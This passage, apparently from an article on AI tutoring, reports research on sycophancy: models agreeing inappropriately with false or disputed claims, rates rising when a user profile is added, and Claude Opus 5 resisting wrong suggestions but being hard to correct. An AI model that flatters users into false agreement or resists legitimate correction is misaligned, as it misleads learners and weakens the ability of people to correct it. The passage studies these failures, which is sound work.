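Some developers offer versions for learning, but these mostly change how the model gives help. ChatGPT's study mode, for example, leaves more of the work to the student but can still miss a mistake, as it did in the elk problem described earlier. Google's LearnLM was better than general models at locating some errors, though the comparison covered only older models.

Commercial models can differ greatly in how often they agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The models agreed inappropriately between 0.2% and 48% of the time, with some Claude models close to zero. Sycophancy therefore doesn't seem inevitable, even though all developers have reasons to please users.

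A rate close to zero can also hide overcorrection. The messages contained false, disputed or unverifiable claims but none that were clearly right, so the test couldn't show whether models would also wrongly reject correct claims. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* warns that reducing sycophancy can make models worse at revising their answers when they should. Claude Opus 5 may be an example, since it resisted wrong suggestions but was also hard to correct. However, the test behind that finding doesn't show whether training against sycophancy was the cause.

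Personalisation could undo some of the progress. OpenAI's response to the failed update included more ways for users to customise ChatGPT. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Another person's profile had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message rather than to the extra text.

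The study used profiles of invented people and messages written to suit them, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. But tutoring software often has similar information about its students. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers consider summarising profiles differently or leaving them out when a task calls for factual correction. For instance, a maths tutor could use a student's profile to choose examples but not to check the student's working.
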